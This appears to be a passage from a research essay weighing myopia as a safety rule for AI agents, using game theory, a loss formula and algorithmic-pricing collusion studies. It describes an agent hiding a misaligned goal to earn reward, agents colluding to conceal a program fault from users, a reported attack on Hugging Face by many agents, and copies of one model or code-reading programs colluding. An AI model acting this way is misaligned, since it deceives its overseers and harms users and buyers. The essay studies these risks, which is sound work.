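Hubinger has also argued that training could favour far-sightedness because it leads an agent to hide a bad goal. Suppose a myopic agent has a goal that differs slightly from the intended one. It pursues that goal openly and loses some reward. If it cared about the future, it would have a reason to hide its goal by behaving as intended, which is the kind of deception that myopia is meant to prevent, and it would earn more reward in every episode. Short-sighted updates could then push it towards caring about the future, if that were a smaller change than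 correcting the goal.

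## Estimating how much useful AI cooperation would be lost

The strictest form of myopia would end every arrangement whose critical discount factor is above zero. The loss depends on how common and how valuable those arrangements are. Counting the possible games suggests that these arrangements are rare, but it gives little information about their value.

### Counting games

In a symmetric game where two players have two actions each and neither is indifferent between any two outcomes, a player can rank the four outcomes in 24 ways. Half of these rankings are the other half with the names of the two actions swapped, which leaves 12 games.

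| Equilibria (without randomising) | Games | Number |
|---|---|---|
| One, which is the best outcome for both | Harmony, concord, peace | 3 |
| Two, one of which is the best outcome for both | Stag hunt, assurance, coordination | 3 |
| Two, with each player preferring a different one | Battle of the sexes, hero | 2 |
| One, which is second best for both | Deadlock, compromise | 2 |
| Two, with each player preferring a different one, and a compromise that is not an equilibrium | Chicken | 1 |
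| One, which is worse for both than another outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, unlike the stag hunt, every equilibrium leaves both players worse off than some other outcome would. The stag hunt also has an equilibrium that is worse for both players, but both players hunting stag is an equilibrium too.

Chicken is a less clear case. Each player can yield or stand firm. Using the ranks as payoffs, a player gets 4 for standing firm alone, 3 if both yield, 2 for yielding alone and 1 if both stand firm. Both would accept yielding together as a compromise, but each would rather stand firm if the other yields. If a player who breaks the compromise has to yield alone from then on, the threshold δ* is (4−3)/(4−2) = 1/2. However, the players could also take turns standing firm, which averages 3 each and needs no patience, so the compromise adds something only if it is worth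 more than 3. If it were worth 3.5, it would add 0.5 per round for each player, and the threshold would be 1/4.

The count is similar when the two players can have different rankings. Marris, Gemp and Piliouras (2023) explain in *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* that 24 rankings for each player give 576 games. Removing duplicates that differ only in the names of the actions leaves 144, and then removing those that differ only in which player is which leaves 78. Anatol Rapoport and Melvin Guyer sorted the 78 into ten categories in 1966. According to *Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives* (2025), Rapoport and Guyer's category for stable games with a deficient equilibrium contains only the prisoner's dilemma.

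Three asymmetric games also have a single equilibrium that is worse for both players than another outcome. In each, only one player is tempted to leave the better outcome, much like the seller in the lemons game. These games fall outside Rapoport and Guyer's category because the tempted player can escape the bad equilibrium by switching first, after which the other does better by switching too. In total, four of the 78 games, or about 5%, have a single equilibrium that is worse for both players than another outcome.

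### Why a count does not measure value

A count treats every ranking as equally common. *A Cartography for 2x2 Symmetric Games*, by Huertas-Rosero, uses a more refined measure that does the same. It places all possible payoffs for symmetric games on the surface of a sphere and calculates the area that each kind of game covers. The prisoner's dilemma covers 1/12 of the surface and games like the stag hunt cover 1/4, exactly their shares of the 12 ranked games. But companies' dealings aren't a random sample of possible games. Companies may seek out exchanges of favours because these are profitable, or avoid them because partners cheat.

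Ranking the payoffs also leaves out how much is at stake. In *Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives*, a player hunts stag if it thinks the other is likely enough to make the same choice. With payoffs of 4 for hunting stag together, 3 for hunting hare while the other hunts stag, 2 for both hunting hare and 1 for hunting stag alone, the required probability is 1/2. Raising the 4 to 100 lowers it to 0.02, and lowering the 1 to −100 raises it to 0.98, though neither change alters the ranking.

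Players can gain from patience even when their rankings of the outcomes don't show it. In deadlock, each player has an action that is better for it whatever the other does. Suppose each player gets 3 if both take that action and 2 if neither does. If only one takes it, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. The equilibrium, where each gets 3, is the second-best outcome for both. Taking turns at 10 and 0 would give each an average of 5, but the player due to get 0 will accept that only if the discount factor δ is at least 3/7.

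Strict rankings also leave out games with ties, which make up 648 of the 726 games in Marris and colleagues' fuller count. *Archetypal games generate diverse models* recounts a Buddhist story about two people chained in place, each with a spoon too long to feed themselves but long enough to feed the other. If feeding the other takes no effort, feeding each other and letting each other starve are both equilibria. Agents that can share information at no loss to themselves, like those in the experiment by Yadav and colleagues, are also indifferent between sharing and withholding it when δ is 0.

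In larger games, a small temptation can destroy a lot of value. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, describe two agents that provide a service together. Each chooses the quality of its part, from 0 to 7, and the service is only as good as the worse part. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service, plus 4 if it chose the lower quality, or plus 2 if both chose the same. The public cares only about quality, and the agents care about it almost as much. Yet the game is a version of the traveller's dilemma, and its only equilibrium is for both to choose 0.

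In a repeated version of this game, both agents get 9 per round if both choose 7. An agent that drops to 6 gets 10 in that round, but if both then choose 0 forever, each gets 2 per round. The threshold discount factor is therefore only (10−9)/(10−2) = 1/8, so slightly patient agents can provide the best possible service instead of the worst, which is what fully myopic agents provide.

### A formula for the loss

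A better estimate starts from value. Let w be the share of all useful cooperative value that arises between agents of different principals. Let f be the part of that share that rests on future punishment or reward, and s the part of *that* which something else would replace, such as enforcement or a trained disposition to cooperate. The share of cooperative value lost with deterrence is then

loss = w × f × (1 − s).

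Suppose a company's agents save it $17 million a year by working with one another and $3 million by dealing with other companies' agents, so w, the share from outside dealings, is 15%. If 60% of the $3 million depends on the prospect of future dealings, $1.8 million is at risk. If contracts and trained habits would preserve half of that, the company would lose $900,000 of its $20 million in savings, or 4.5%.

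The table puts this example between two others. The inputs are illustrative assumptions chosen to cover a wide range, and none comes from data on deployed agents.

| Case | w | f | s | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5% |
| Middle | 15% | 0.6 | 0.5 | 4.5% |
| High | 50% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 32% |

The high case is 64 times the low one. w contributes a factor of 10, replacement a factor of 4, and f a factor of 1.6. The three inputs rank in the same order by effect when each is changed alone in the middle case.

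| Input changed | Loss with the low-case value | Loss with the high-case value |
|---|---|---|
| w | 1.5% | 15% |
| f | 3.75% | 6% |
| s | 1.8% | 7.2% |

The formula multiplies its inputs, so a 10% increase in w has the same effect as a 10% increase in f. But the share w has the widest plausible range, so better information about it would narrow the estimate the most.

To measure w, somebody would have to estimate how much worse off principals and third parties would be if each joint activity stopped. Counting agents or messages would not be enough, because one message between two companies' agents may settle a large purchase, while thousands of messages within a team may only move files around. Principals' agents can also interact without cooperating usefully. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, cite a sample of over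 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon in which more than a third of the sellers had automated their pricing by 2015. Those programs worked for different principals and responded to one another, but buyers were better off if the programs did not cooperate.

The input f would be hard to measure even with complete records, as the dispute among biologists over reciprocity suggests. The records may not show whether two companies' agents keep helping each other to avoid losing the other's help or because each gains immediately.

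The formula also assumes that agents give the future no weight. If a milder rule left them with a δ of 0.3, and thresholds were spread evenly between 0 and 1, they would keep 30% of the value that depends on future incentives. The middle estimate of the loss would then fall from 4.5% to about 3.2%.

The real relationship may be much less smooth. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a model by Moon and Conitzer in which agents on a network learn from their neighbours who has defected, and punish the defector. As the conditions gradually changed, the largest group that could sustain cooperation shrank suddenly from all the agents to none. A rule that seems to prevent little cooperation could therefore prevent a great deal if developers tightened it slightly.

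Value could also be lost inside one organisation, since the two agents providing a service could belong to the same principal. But the principal could then fix the problem by changing the agents' rewards, as in Holmstrom's teams. This is much easier than reaching an agreement with another company.

### Adding the loss of foresight

The formula covers only deterrence, but a rule that sets δ to 0 also removes foresight. Suppose that 75% of cooperative value arises in teams with a shared goal and that half of that share comes from work with delayed benefits. Without approval rewards, the rule then puts 37.5% of all cooperative value at risk.

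That is more than the lost deterrence in any of the three cases. The comparison with the high case isn't quite fair, though, because if half of all cooperative value arises between different principals, aligned teams can account for at most half, not 75%. Lost foresight would then put at most 25% of the value at risk, less than the 32% lost with deterrence.

With 75% of cooperation in aligned teams, w can be at most 25%. Deterrence would then account for a loss of 7.5% with the middle values of f and s, and 16% with the high-case values. So as long as most cooperation is within aligned teams, foresight is the larger concern.

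Approval rewards could recover much of this value, to the extent that overseers recognise useful work in advance. They would have to recover 80% of it to reduce the loss of foresight from 37.5% to 7.5%.

### How much collusion myopia might prevent

Calvano and colleagues tested how much collusion between pricing programs depends on patience by having pairs of Q-learning programs set prices for competing products. Each program chose among 15 prices and remembered only the prices from the previous round. The researchers measured collusion as a profit gain, where 0% is the profit under competition and 100% is what the two sellers would earn by setting prices together as a monopoly. With a discount factor of 0.95, the average gain over 1,000 pairs was 85%.

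The programs sustained these prices by punishing price cuts. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round, the other cut its price in the next. Both then gradually returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven rounds. The punishment made the original price cut unprofitable more than 95% of the time.

Lowering δ to 0.35 removed most of the collusion, with the profit gain falling smoothly from over 80% to 16%. The 16% may overstate the remaining collusion, because the programs could choose only certain prices, and rounding the competitive price up to the next available one would by itself produce a gain of about 12%. Under grim trigger, the monopoly price is sustainable only when δ is at least about 0.40, but the programs' profits began to fall well before δ was that low.

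Below 0.35 the gain rose slightly again, which the theory does not predict. Calvano and colleagues think this happened because δ also affects learning. A lower δ gives recent payoffs more weight relative to what a program has already learned, which can make learning worse when programs are still experimenting a lot. They also discuss an older experiment by Waltman and Kaymak, in which programs with no patience or memory restricted output even more than programs with both. The impatient programs had probably failed to learn the best strategy, and myopia would not prevent high prices that arise from such mistakes.

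These results are from 2020, and the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds or more to settle on their prices. The pricing experiment by Keppo and colleagues found that patience had a similar effect in language models. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) studied a more realistic situation, in which sellers deploy trained pricing agents that have limited time to adapt to an unfamiliar rival. It tested Q-learning programs, language models and a third type of learning program. When the sellers had equal costs, each type had at least one equilibrium in which the sellers colluded.

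The Q-learning programs colluded less when they interacted for fewer rounds. Luo and colleagues varied the length of the interaction rather than the discount factor, so this result supports the case for myopia only indirectly. They also found no evidence of credible threats between pairs of trained programs, and suggest that realistic collusion may not rely on such threats. If so, some trained programs would keep prices high even if they stopped caring about retaliation.

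In Calvano and colleagues' experiment, the profit gain was still 71% when one seller's costs were a quarter of the other's, but Luo and colleagues found that unequal costs substantially reduced collusion once sellers could choose which trained program to deploy and how it should adapt. If collusion is rarer in real markets than in the earlier experiments, myopia would prevent less of it.

Suppose the harm to buyers from collusion between agents would equal 6% of all useful cooperative value. Reducing the profit gain from 85% to 16% removes about four fifths of the collusion, so if the harm falls in proportion, the benefit is about 4.9% of that value. This is slightly more than the 4.5% lost with deterrence in the middle case, but far less than the value that a rule without approval rewards would put at risk. Preventing deception would add to the benefit.

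A δ low enough to undermine collusion still allows some useful exchanges. The minimum δ for exchanging favours every round is the cost of a favour divided by its benefit, so agents with a δ of 0.35 could still exchange favours worth at least 2.9 times what they cost. A rule that applied only to agents setting prices against rivals would lose even less useful cooperation because, as Conitzer and Oesterheld note, people generally want firms to compete on price.

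### Harmful coordination that needs no patience

Agents with a shared aim can coordinate on something harmful for the same reason they can coordinate on something useful. If two agents both want to hide a fault in a program from its users, neither gains by reporting it, so no threat is needed to keep them quiet. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which hundreds of OpenAI agents took part. Myopia could stop a harmful plan that requires a sacrifice now for a later gain, but not one in which every step benefits the agents immediately.

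Copies of one model may be able to collude even when their interests conflict. Conitzer and Oesterheld consider an agent that plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. The agent might reason that its copy will probably do whatever it does, so it is really choosing between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. This reasoning holds under evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what one would expect to happen given that one took it, but not under causal decision theory, because one agent's choice does not cause the other's.

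How an AI agent learns partly determines which decision theory it would follow. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite some learning methods that lead to evidential behaviour and one that leads to causal behaviour. Two rival sellers using copies of an evidential agent could both charge a high price in a single round, without expecting to meet again.

Agents that can read each other's code have another way to cooperate in one round. A simple program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting a different one. But even a trivial difference between the two programs makes both defect.

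A sturdier program cooperates outright with a small probability, such as 1%. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the result. Two such programs always cooperate, because the chain of simulations eventually ends in a cooperative move. A program that always defects against it gets 5 in 1% of cases and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.04. It would have got 3 by cooperating.

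Conitzer and Oesterheld apply this to two charitable funds, each with a final $10,000 to spend. Both value a dollar spent on climate change at 2, whichever fund spends it, and each values a dollar spent on cleaning up its own town at 3. Each fund values the result at 40,000 if both support the climate, but only 30,000 if both clean up their own towns. A fund that cleans up its town while the other supports the climate gets 50,000, so both would clean up their towns. If their agents could read each other's code, they could both support the climate instead, even though neither fund will have money left to reward or punish the other afterwards.

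Replacing "support the climate" with "charge a high price" turns the funds into colluding sellers. Code that agents can inspect would therefore raise s, the share of useful cooperation that survives without patience, but myopia would then prevent less collusion. Contracts have less of this drawback if whoever enforces them refuses to enforce price agreements.

### Whether the loss would stay small

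One argument that the loss would be small is that most valuable cooperation between agents takes place on behalf of a single principal, which keeps w low. Different principals can often write contracts, which increased cooperation more than repetition did in *CoopEval*. Some models are also generous without any prospect of reward. Repetition may be unreliable anyway. Conitzer and Oesterheld call it a rather brittle solution, because a small change in conditions can end cooperation and because agents must still settle on one of many possible equilibria. It also cannot help in a situation that arises only once, such as a nuclear war.

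However, Conitzer and Oesterheld expect interactions between AI systems to become more common and higher-stakes as AI controls more of the world. If many of these interactions are open-ended dealings between different principals, w could become large. Such dealings are also the hardest to put in a contract. Two companies can specify a price for an hour of computing capacity, but they can't list every favour their agents might ask of each other over five years. Unlike a myopic partner, one that expects to need help later has a reason to be accommodating in cases that no contract covers.

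Some of the proposed substitutes need foresight themselves. In what Conitzer and Oesterheld call disarmament, players take turns giving up some of their options before a game begins. Each player gives up options because it expects the other to continue, and it checks that the other has done so before taking its next step. Agents that ignored everything beyond the current step would have no reason to start.

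The loss therefore depends heavily on whether substitutes improve as dealings between principals grow. If w rose from 15% to 50% while f stayed at 0.6 and s at 0.5, the loss would rise from 4.5% to 15%. To keep it at 4.5%, s would have to reach 0.85. That seems achievable for standard purchases, where a platform can hold the payment until the goods arrive, but much harder for favours that nobody can specify in advance.
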